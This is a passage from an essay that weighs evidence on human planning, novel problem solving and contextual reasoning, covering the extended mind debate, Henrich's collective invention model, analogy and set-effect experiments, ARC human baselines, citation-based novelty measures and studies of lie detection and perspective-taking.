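Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. More generally, they argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

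One objection is that somebody could take the notebook away, whereas a person can always bring their mind to a task. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether the notebook is reliably there when the person needs it. Brains also fail at times, for example in sleep or drunkenness, and nobody concludes from this that memory is not part of the mind.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call this kind of argument the "coupling-constitution fallacy". It infers that a thing is *part* of someone's thinking because it is closely connected with the thinker. A nerve makes a muscle contract, but the nerve is not part of the muscle. In their view, a process is cognitive only if it involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. They argue that Otto's thoughts meet this condition but the words in his notebook don't, because those words get their meaning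 from how English speakers use them. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they add the demanding condition that the person and the tool must together take responsibility for what they do.

Both sides can agree that Otto finds the museum with his notebook and probably doesn't without it. They disagree about which of these results is *his*, and a researcher can report both without settling that. The dispute also has less to do with colleges than it may seem. Adams and Aizawa list Clark's conditions for counting a resource as part of a mind, and one is that the person accepts what it provides more or less automatically, unlike other people's opinions. The student's diary might meet this condition, but her tutor's advice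 wouldn't, because she ought to think about it first.

### Navigating a ship

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a larger system, the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Near land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the direction of each by telephone. Another sailor wrote the directions down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position.

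Hutchins argued that the team and its instruments could do things that no member could do alone, and that the instruments did more than strengthen abilities the sailors already had. Finding the position without a chart is a problem in trigonometry, but a plotter with a chart only has to draw straight lines. We can't find the plotter's own contribution by taking away the chart, because he would then be doing a different task.

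The ship's main compass once failed on the way into harbour, and the crew had to do several extra calculations for every sighting. After many attempts they settled into an efficient way of sharing the work. According to Hutchins, nobody had designed it. Each sailor had adjusted to what the others were doing, so not every good arrangement comes from somebody's foresight.

### Invention as the work of groups

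The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a similar claim about invention. In 2004 he published a model in which everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member, for example at making fishing nets. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then someone makes a better one by luck or by experiment. A larger group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce an improvement. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

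Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if N, the number of learners, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how much copies vary. If α is five times β, the group needs at least 84 learners. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, it needs about 616. A group that shrinks below the minimum gradually loses the skill, even though its members are as clever as before.

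Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists had found that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have stopped because they had better uses for their time.

Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the idea in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They argue that inventions come mainly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of ideas that the inventor happened to get from other people. On this view, the rate of invention depends on how many people share ideas, how well connected they are, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they differ.

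The evidence that larger populations have more kinds of tools is mixed. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools that ten societies in Oceania used before industrial technology arrived. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. But Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000. It is also uncertain which causes which, since better fishing tools can feed more people.

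Experiments avoid that problem. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they copied and improved an arrowhead and a fishing net. Larger groups were better at preserving the complicated net. But Derex and Boyd reported in 2016 that groups made more progress when their members could not all see each other's work, because they then tried a wider range of ideas.

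Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the whole approach in the same year, arguing that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the number and complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on the environment than on population. Henrich and others disputed their reading of the evidence. The experiments make it plausible that group size *can* matter, but it is still unclear how much of human history it explains.

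Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, conclude that because human achievement is collective, the individual is the wrong unit of comparison. That goes too far for a dispute about what makes a single mind generally intelligent. We can't infer what each member of a society can do from its inventions, just as we can't infer what each mountain guide can do from the guides' pooled score. But if great inventions need a large stock of other people's ideas, they are poor evidence of what one human brain can do by itself, which weakens one use of Einstein as an example.

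### Who gets the credit for a plan?

If people's achievements depend mostly on supports, people are weaker planners than those achievements suggest. The New York trial is some evidence for this, because supports that the students hadn't arranged nearly doubled the number who finished within three years. The trials of single supports are much weaker evidence, because weekly deadlines and if-then plans add too little to explain how people complete degrees.

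The opposing reading is that arranging supports is itself planning. A student who enrols on a course because she knows she won't study on her own has foreseen a problem and dealt with it, which shows more foresight than buying the textbook and relying on willpower. The same goes for Otto, who has to write in his notebook today for it to help him next week.

This reading is right about supports that people choose or maintain for themselves, but they don't deserve credit for everything those supports contain. A student who attends a course deserves credit for enrolling, for persuading her sister to collect the children and for turning up in bad weather, but not for the design of the course, which was someone else's work. People can also choose supports badly, as the students who set themselves useless deadlines did.

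Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by removing a support and seeing what people do. If the college dropped its tutorials, some students would gradually give up their studies and others would start a study group. Those who started one would have shown that they could plan for themselves, even though they never worked unaided. None of the trials described here measured this over a year or more.

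They also provide no human baseline for planning over years without any support. Such a baseline is hard to imagine, since even people who live alone have probably learned to use tools such as calendars. If a definition requires unsupported planning, nobody has shown that most people can meet it. If it allows ordinary supports, the graduation figures are evidence that people can.

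## Novel problem solving: problems new to the solver and ideas new to the world

Besides planning, Hassabis wants a general intelligence to come up with ideas as original as general relativity. His critics reply, correctly, that hardly anyone does. It is much harder to believe that people rarely come up with anything new, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea *psychologically* creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if it is also, as far as we know, new to the world. A girl who works out for herself that two odd numbers always add up to an even number has a psychologically creative idea, even though it has been in textbooks for centuries. Every historically creative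 idea is also psychologically creative, because an idea that is new to the world is new to the first person who has it. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden denies that creativity belongs only to "a tiny Romantic elite".

Chomsky often pointed out that people constantly say and understand sentences they have never met before. With 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs, the pattern of "the dentist painted the canoe behind the library" yields 500 billion sentences, which would take about 16,000 years to read at one per second. Most of them are silly, but any English speaker could understand them.

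The sentence about the dentist is probably new to the world too, so an idea has to be valuable as well as new to be rare. Understanding a new sentence is also weak evidence of novel problem solving, because speakers use a grammar they have already learned. To see how people manage without a learned procedure, psychologists have to give them problems they don't know how to solve.

### Noticing that an old solution fits

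The psychologist Karl Duncker devised one such problem. A patient has a stomach tumour on which the doctor can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour without harming the healthy tissue? A good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

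Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave the problem to American students, some of whom had first read about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force but not small groups, so the general sends a small group down each road, timed to arrive together. Of 50 students who read no story, 8 per cent thought of combining weak rays. In another experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might help, 11 out of 12 students found the answer. Without the hint, only 3 out of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had noticed the connection.

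Most of these students could evidently apply the general's solution but didn't realise that it was relevant. The students who read no story still made about two other proposals each, such as making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays, though not all would work. When Gick and Holyoak asked 45 other students what the general should do, 49 per cent thought of dividing the army. The same idea was about six times as common when the problem was about soldiers as when it was about rays, so neither figure can serve as a general human success rate on unfamiliar problems.

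In a later set of experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to help students extract the general idea from the stories. It helped to read two stories with the same solution, such as the general's and one about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw water on a blaze at once, and to describe what they had in common. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then tested how long the benefit lasts. All the students in this table had compared two such stories:

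| When they got the ray problem | Solved it before a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately (19 students) | 47% | 68% |
| After 30 minutes on another task (35 students) | 11% | 71% |
| A week later (15 students) | 7% | 47% |

After half an hour of filling in an unrelated questionnaire, students who had read a story were no more likely to solve the problem unprompted than students who had read none, about 10 per cent of whom solve it. Most of those who had read the story still found the answer once they had the hint. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got more students to notice the connection even after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them and slightly rewording the ray problem.

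People do much better when the old problem looks like the new one. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the ray problem. Several days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to repair the broken filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser, which resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. At full strength, the laser would shatter the glass. Without any hint, 81 per cent thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10 per cent of students who had used other textbooks.

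Some psychologists object that memorising stories in a laboratory has little to do with ordinary life. A 2015 experiment by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, answers part of this objection. They asked people to argue persuasively by analogy in situations that resembled films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation looked like the film, 70 per cent used the film in their analogy, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying structure matched. Experts are better at recognising shared structure when appearances differ. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, studied scientists during laboratory meetings and found that they often drew analogies from structure rather than surface resemblance.

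Although only 20 per cent of people succeeded without a hint, 92 per cent succeeded with one, which makes it hard to argue that people can't solve novel problems. People lack the habit of searching their memory for a solution that came from somewhere else, and outside a laboratory nobody tells them when to look.

### Habits that block a solution

Experience can also prevent people from seeing an easy answer. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the largest, pouring off 21 once and then 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems with this kind of solution, then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The long method still works, but it is easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3.

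About 83 per cent used the long method on problems like this, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of people who hadn't done the earlier problems. That could be sensible, since a method that has just worked five times is worth trying again. But Luchins also included a problem on which the long method fails: jars of 28, 76 and 3 units, and a target of 25. The answer is 28 − 3, but about 64 per cent of the practised group didn't find it, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A warning ("Don't be blind") helped more than half of those who received it to break the habit.

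Duncker's candle problem works in a similar way. People have to fix candles to a door or screen using boxes, matches and drawing pins. The solution is to pin the boxes up as shelves. All seven of Duncker's participants solved it when the boxes were empty, but only three out of seven did when the boxes held the candles, matches and pins. Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 students in 1952, and 86 per cent succeeded with empty boxes, compared with 41 per cent with full ones. Seeing a box hold something apparently makes it harder to think of the box as a shelf.

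In both experiments, nearly everyone solved the problem under good conditions, so failures under bad conditions don't show a lack of ability. But those failures do count against any definition of general intelligence that requires people to solve such problems regardless of what they have just been doing.

Young children are less prone to this kind of blindness. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter reported in 2000 that five-year-olds solved a simple version of the box problem equally fast whether the box was full or empty, while six- and seven-year-olds were slower when it was full. But five-year-olds are bad at inventing tools. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) put a bucket at the bottom of a tube and gave children a pipe cleaner. The children could bend the end into a hook and lift the bucket out by its handle, but three- to five-year-olds consistently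 failed to think of this.

Children aged four to seven already knew to pick a ready-made hook for the job, and even the youngest could make one after watching an adult do it. Thinking of making one unprompted comes later. According to the website Cognition and Culture, just over half of the eight-year-olds and 80 per cent of the ten-year-olds succeeded. Beck and colleagues describe eight-year-olds as performing at mature levels, which overstates a success rate of just over half. Another team found similar rates among African Bushman children, so the difficulty isn't limited to children who grow up surrounded by manufactured tools.

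### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

Riddles like the ray problem are few, and some participants have met them before. In 2019 Chollet, who thinks intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills, published a much larger collection of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, but the rules require only basic ideas, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

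Here is a tiny invented puzzle of the same kind, with R for a red square, B for a blue one and a dot for an empty one:

| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | New grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | R · · | · · · | · R · | · · · | · · B |
| Middle | · · B | · · · | · B · | · R · | R · · |
| Bottom | · · · | R · B | · · · | · B · | · · R |

A rule that fits both examples is that coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another square. The first example, where red moves down two squares and blue moves down one, would also fit a rule that they always move those distances, or that every coloured square goes to the bottom row. The second example rules out both, because red moves down only one square and stops above blue. In the new grid, the left red square falls to the bottom row, the right one is already there, and blue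 lands on top of the right one. The answer is an empty top row, a middle row of · · B and a bottom row of R · R. Real ARC grids can be up to 30 squares wide, and their rules are often harder to spot.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on the 800 public puzzles. Most people received five puzzles at random, with three attempts at each and no time limit. On average, participants solved 76 per cent of puzzles from the easier half and 64 per cent from the harder half. On the first attempt, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent. Many people dropped out partway, particularly from the harder half, so the 64 per cent could be as low as 56 or as high as 69, depending on how the dropouts would have done.

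These averages hide large differences between people. On the harder puzzles, 34 per cent of people solved every one they tried and 17 per cent solved none. If everyone had tried five and had the same 64 per cent chance of solving each, about 11 per cent would have solved all five (0.64^5) and fewer than 1 per cent would have solved none. Some of the gap arises because some people left after one or two puzzles, and solving all or none is more likely with fewer puzzles. The rest is probably due to differences in ability or effort.

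LeGris and colleagues also report a much more impressive figure, that at least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles. They take this as a sign that typical online workers could in principle solve the vast majority. But about ten or eleven people tried each puzzle, and somebody in a group often succeeds where most of its members fail. If each person has a chance p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is

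1 − (1 − p)^10

If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, a group of ten has an 89 per cent chance of including someone who can. There may therefore be no single person who could solve all 790 puzzles, just as there may be no mountain guide who could match the guides' pooled score.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people tested in a conference room solved 62 per cent of the harder puzzles they attempted. The final collection left out puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. On the remaining puzzles, 66 per cent of all attempts succeeded, and the average success rate per puzzle was 75 per cent. Neither occupation nor self-reported skill at mathematics, programming or puzzles clearly predicted performance, which is some evidence that people weren't relying on specialised training.

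Chollet and colleagues conclude that humans can solve all the puzzles, and the public leaderboard lists a human panel at 100 per cent. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, calls that figure misleading because its author knows of no person who has achieved it. On one set used for testing AI systems, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, so the post puts the average person's score at 53 per cent or lower. It adds that this score might understate people's ability, because some puzzles may have more than one defensible answer and because participants had 90 minutes and earned five dollars per correct answer, which gave them an incentive to skip difficult puzzles.

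In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, players have to discover the aim of each game as well as its rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each candidate game, which qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The organisers again say that humans can solve 100 per cent. But in ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, which are easier than the secret ones, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 plays in total, or 42 per cent. Many of the other players got a long way. In one game, only two of 14 players finished all nine levels, but at least eight others finished six or more.

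An ordinary adult can solve many problems of a kind they have never seen, often within minutes and for little money. Most people fail, however, if the standard is success nearly every time. The 100 per cent figures combine the successes of a whole group, so they overstate what each person can do.

### Counting ideas that are new to the world

Researchers can't read every scientific paper to see whether it contains a new idea, so they look for unusual combinations in papers' reference lists. Brian Uzzi and colleagues did this in 2013 for 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals cited in a paper, they compared how often the pair occurs across the scientific literature with how often it would occur if the references were shuffled at random. Chemistry journals are often cited with one another but rarely with a journal of medieval history.

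Most papers relied overwhelmingly on common pairs, but in about four papers out of ten, at least a tenth of the pairs were rarer than chance would produce. Papers that combined a very conventional core with a few unusual pairs were the most successful. About 9 per cent of them were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, nearly double the rate for papers in general.

In 2017, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan used a stricter test, counting a paper published in 2001 as novel only if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 11 per cent did. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 per cent after fifteen years, but they took longer to attract attention and appeared in less prestigious journals than expected. A committee that counts citations after three years will therefore tend to overlook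 them.

Patents seem far more inventive by this kind of measure. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. Hyejin Youn and colleagues reported in 2015 that, for well over a century, roughly 60 per cent of patents had introduced a new combination of codes. New codes themselves have become rare, so most invention now combines existing technologies.

The 11 and 60 per cent depend on how finely journals and technologies are divided into categories. Finer categories allow more combinations, which makes a new one easier to find, so the two figures don't show that inventors are five times as original as scientists. All these studies start with people who have published a paper or obtained a patent. UNESCO counted the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, or about one person in 860, so the rest of humanity barely appears in these records.

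### Is new work becoming less disruptive?

Some papers make earlier work obsolete, and others build on it. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the difference in 2023 for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure counts later papers in three groups. Let a be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The score is

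D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and its references, and two cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 suggests that readers no longer need the older work, and a score near −1 suggests that they always read the two together.

Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Patents showed a similar fall from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers and patents grew greatly.

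Critics think much of the decline comes from the data. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that the databases contain papers with no recorded references, often because the record is incomplete. With no references for later papers to cite, b and c are zero, and the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records are more common for early years, and Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to them. Park and colleagues have replied that the decline remains when they allow for these papers. Alexander Petersen and colleagues also point out that reference lists have grown longer. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them, which lowers the score even if the research is just as original.

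The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less to the shortfall argument than it might seem. If the decline is real, it is a change in the average paper, and nobody supposes that scientists in 2010 had only a tenth of the ability of scientists in 1945. They had more literature to read, different incentives and far more colleagues. The measure can change greatly while people's abilities stay much the same, so it is a poor guide to those abilities.

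### What the records leave out

Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so unusual journal pairs can't be counted. The disruption formula would give it a perfect score only because it has no references, as it does for papers whose references are missing from the record. Journal pairs can also mislead when a paper does have references, since a mathematician can have a startling idea while citing the same three journals as everyone else, and a dull paper can cite an odd pair of journals because two departments shared a grant. Citations also measure whether other people noticed an idea, which depends on where it appeared and who wrote it.

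Most new ideas are never published or patented. Eric von Hippel and colleagues looked for such ideas by surveying representative samples of the public. In results published in 2011, 6.1 per cent of British adults had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years, such as a tool or a piece of sports equipment, excluding copies of products they could have bought. The figure was 5.2 per cent in the United States and 3.7 per cent in Japan. Hardly any of the British inventors had protected their ideas with a patent or anything similar. Some had probably reinvented something that already existed without knowing it, but even if half of them had, roughly one British adult in 33 would have made something new to the world in those three years.

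The claim that people rarely have ideas that are new to the world is still plausible for ideas that change a science, an art or an industry, such as general relativity. It is doubtful for small practical inventions, such as a better bicycle trailer, and nobody keeps count of new jokes, recipes or excuses.

### Which kind of novelty could a definition require?

In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, ill with fever in what is now Indonesia, thought of natural selection as an explanation of how species change. He wrote it up and posted it to Charles Darwin, who had worked out the same idea some twenty years earlier but not published it. Because of Darwin, Wallace's idea was new only to Wallace. If Darwin had drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*, the idea would have been new to the world, or much closer to it, but Wallace's intelligence would have been the same.

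Whether an idea is new to the world depends on what everyone else has already thought, so this kind of novelty is an odd thing to require of an individual mind. It also depends on how much of other people's work the inventor could draw on, if Henrich and Muthukrishna are right that invention is largely a group product. Hassabis's own "Einstein Test" requires an idea that is extraordinarily difficult and new to the solver, but not one that is new to the world. Physicists have had general relativity since 1915, so a system that arrived at it from the knowledge of 1911 would be in Wallace's position.

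Novelty to the world is useful as evidence because a person can't have copied an idea that nobody had. But a newly invented puzzle gives nearly the same assurance without requiring a genius to solve it. Hassabis's standard excludes nearly everybody because of its difficulty rather than its demand for novelty.

A definition could more reasonably require the ability to solve *some* problems that the solver hasn't learned a procedure for, in more than one area of life. Working out how to drain an unfamiliar washing machine would count, and so would solving an ARC puzzle. But the definition shouldn't require ARC puzzles in particular, because one in six of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved none of the harder ones they tried. Those participants were given at most five puzzles, all of the same type, and may be good at solving other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

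The threshold also has to allow for hints and bad habits. A definition that required people to notice a distant analogy unprompted would exclude most of Gick and Holyoak's students, and one that required them never to get stuck on a familiar method would exclude most of Luchins's participants. Almost all the students met a lower threshold by applying the general's solution to a tumour after a hint that one of the stories might help.

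## Contextual reasoning: how well people read each other

Contextual reasoning is hard to measure because people who misread each other often think they have understood. A student who can't work out how to treat the tumour knows that she is stuck, but someone who takes a polite refusal of a dinner invitation for a yes may not find out until the guest fails to arrive. Psychologists who test contextual reasoning in laboratories mostly report that people do badly. Linguists who record ordinary conversations report that people misunderstand each other often and usually sort it out within seconds.

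### Finding the facts that matter

Suppose Colin asks Marta whether she is coming to the pub, and she answers, "My sister's train gets in at eight." She hasn't mentioned the pub, but he understands at once that she isn't coming. To understand this, he has to supply facts that she left out: it is half past seven, the station is twenty minutes away, and people generally meet relatives who come to visit. With other facts, the same answer would mean something else. She may mean that she can stay until eight if the pub is next to the station, or that she would love to come if she has been avoiding her sister.

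Colin knows many other things about Marta, trains and eight o'clock, and almost all of them are useless here. He can't check them all, because facts can matter in combination, and someone who knew only a thousand facts would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three to consider. He can't rule many out in advance either, since nearly any fact could matter on some occasion. For example, the fact that the trains are electric makes no difference to Marta's answer unless there has been a power cut.

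In their 1986 book *Relevance*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson proposed an account of how listeners manage this. They define a remark as more relevant when the listener can draw more worthwhile conclusions from it, and less relevant when doing so takes more effort. The conclusions that count are those that require combining the remark with what the listener already knows, along with any reasons to hold an old belief more firmly or give it up. Speakers imply that their remarks are worth the effort of understanding, and as relevant as they are able and willing to make them. A listener can therefore try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough.

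Colin has just asked a question, so he expects an answer. Marta's mention of a train and a sister reminds him that people often meet visitors at stations. If Marta is going to the station, she has to leave now, so she isn't coming to the pub. That answers his question, so he stops interpreting her reply. The theory also explains why Marta didn't just say no. Her answer takes slightly more effort to understand, but it also gives him a reason, so he won't conclude that she dislikes his company.

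There is no agreed way to measure the effort or the conclusions, so the theory is better at explaining interpretations afterwards than at predicting them. But it does imply that listeners who stop at the first satisfactory interpretation will be fast and usually right, and will sometimes make mistakes because they forget a relevant fact, such as that the pub is next to the station.

### Spotting lies

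Lies are a hard test of contextual reasoning, because the speaker wants the listener to get it wrong. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of research in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly classified 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, so they did better than chance on truths and slightly worse than chance on lies.

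There is also little sign that a few people are especially good at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual scores and found that they clustered near the average. The best score was about 75 per cent, no higher than the best they would expect if that many people were guessing. Someone who tosses a coin to judge twelve statements will get at least nine right about 7 per cent of the time. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

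The judges had little to go on. Psychologists have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and most have no connection with lying, while the rest have only a weak one. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared the behaviour that makes people *seem* dishonest with the behaviour that really accompanies lies. The two matched quite well, so Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that the right ones are just too faint. If so, judges score 54 per cent mostly because liars hide their lies well.

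The experiments also contain far more lies than most conversations do. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, notes that half of the statements in the usual design are lies. Suppose that only one statement in ten is a lie in ordinary life. Somebody who believed everything would then be right 90 per cent of the time. Somebody who judged as people did in the experiments, correctly identifying 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, would be right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.1 × 47 + 0.9 × 61 = 59.6). A habit of trusting people is therefore sensible outside the laboratory, although it occasionally does us serious harm.

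People usually discover lies through other information rather than by watching the liar. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked about two hundred students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from somebody else, from physical evidence or from a confession, often days or months later. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The students could not report lies they had never discovered, so the survey cannot measure what share of lies people catch.

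### Guessing thoughts and tone

Most speakers aren't trying to deceive anyone, so a fairer test is whether people can tell what an ordinary person was thinking. The psychologist William Ickes developed such a test in the late 1980s. A hidden camera films two people chatting in a waiting room. Afterwards, with their consent, each watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches the film again, paused at the partner's stopping points, and guesses what the partner wrote. Independent raters give each guess two points if it is essentially the same as what the partner wrote, one if it is similar and none if it is different. The score is the percentage of available points earned.

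Ickes reports that strangers typically score about 20 per cent when guessing each other's thoughts, and close friends and married couples about 30 to 35 per cent. Each guess earns up to two points, so a typical stranger guessing ten thoughts gets four points out of twenty, perhaps by guessing two thoughts correctly and missing the other eight.

These scores are low, but it is hard to know what a good score would be. A man nodding along to a story may be thinking about his parking meter without showing it, and his partner can miss that thought but still follow everything he says. The scores also depend on effort. In 2001 Kristi Klein and Sara Hodges paid some people for accurate guesses about a stranger's thoughts. Both men and women did better when paid, and a difference between the sexes disappeared. At least some of the errors therefore came from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability.

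Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues studied a simpler judgement in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). Students sent a partner short statements on everyday subjects, some sincere and some sarcastic, and the partner had to say which was which. Senders expected their partners to get about 78 per cent right. The partners got 73 per cent right when the statements were voice recordings but 56 per cent when they were emails, barely better than guessing.

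The senders apparently heard their own tone in the words and forgot that the reader wouldn't. In a later experiment, senders who first read their messages aloud in the wrong tone became less overconfident. The readers were overconfident too, and believed they had judged the tone correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Their overconfidence is a more serious problem than the errors themselves, because a reader who feels sure has no reason to ask what the sender meant.

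But a single sentence from a partner in an experiment has almost no context. A friend who receives "Great weather for a barbecue" can look out of the window to check whether it is sarcastic. The experiment shows that people convey tone poorly in a single sentence and don't realise it, but not how well they understand an email from someone they know about something they have both been discussing.

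### What the other person can't see

In the most troubling experiments, people have all the information they need and don't use it. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, had two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of compartments. One, the director, told the other which objects to move. Some compartments were closed on the director's side. The listener also hid an object in a bag, so the director clearly didn't know what it was.

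Suppose the bag contains a roll of sticky tape, and a cassette tape is in plain view of both people. The director says, "Move the tape." She can only mean the cassette, because she doesn't know about the roll. Yet listeners often took her to mean the hidden object, and in 30 per cent of cases like this one they tried to move the bag. When the hidden object didn't fit the description, nobody made the mistake.

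Keysar and colleagues also report that 71 per cent of people made the error at least once in four attempts, so most people "failed" if a single error counts as failure. This is roughly what we would expect from the 30 per cent error rate, since someone who makes a mistake in three cases out of ten has a 76 per cent chance of making at least one in four attempts (1 − 0.7^4).

*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes how Keysar and colleagues tried to make the director's ignorance obvious by having participants take the director's role during practice and, in one experiment, giving the director a false belief about what was in the bag. Neither step reduced the errors. Western individualism doesn't seem to explain them, since *Perspective-taking across cultures* reports the same bias in Taiwanese and British adults.

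Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults can distinguish what they know from what somebody else knows, but don't reliably do so when they interpret what that person says. This is another example of the difference between competence and performance, because anyone in the experiment who stopped to think could have said that the director didn't know about the roll of tape.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, attributed the listeners' mistakes to the director, who worked for the experimenters and read from a script. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her would normally be more specific and say "the cassette tape". Listeners expect this, so when they hear only "the tape", they look for whatever best fits the word, which is often the hidden roll. To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment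 online with ordinary participants as directors. Some had to send the original script for the crucial instructions, and others used their own words. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, did the same with 116 pairs.

| Experiment | Director's words | Cases in which the listener chose the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar and colleagues | Scripted | 30% |
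| Hawkins and Goodman | Scripted | 43% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Free | 24% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Scripted | 51% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Free | 20% |

Listeners made roughly half as many errors when directors chose their own words. In a separate experiment with simple shapes, speakers used about one and a quarter more words per description when they knew that the listener might see something the speaker couldn't. Listeners also learned during the larger experiment. Across both conditions, they went wrong in 43 per cent of the first crucial cases and 30 per cent of the fourth. After each mistake, the computer put the object back and the pair tried again, so they had some chance to discover that the director's descriptions needed more thought.

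The apparent failures are better described as the result of listeners saving effort by relying on speakers to be clear, which works well as long as speakers are clear. Hawkins and Goodman argue that these failures are really successes, because they result from a sophisticated expectation about how people speak. But even a careless director can't be referring to something she doesn't know about, so a listener who reaches for it has made a mistake. Listeners still made this mistake in a fifth of cases when directors spoke freely.

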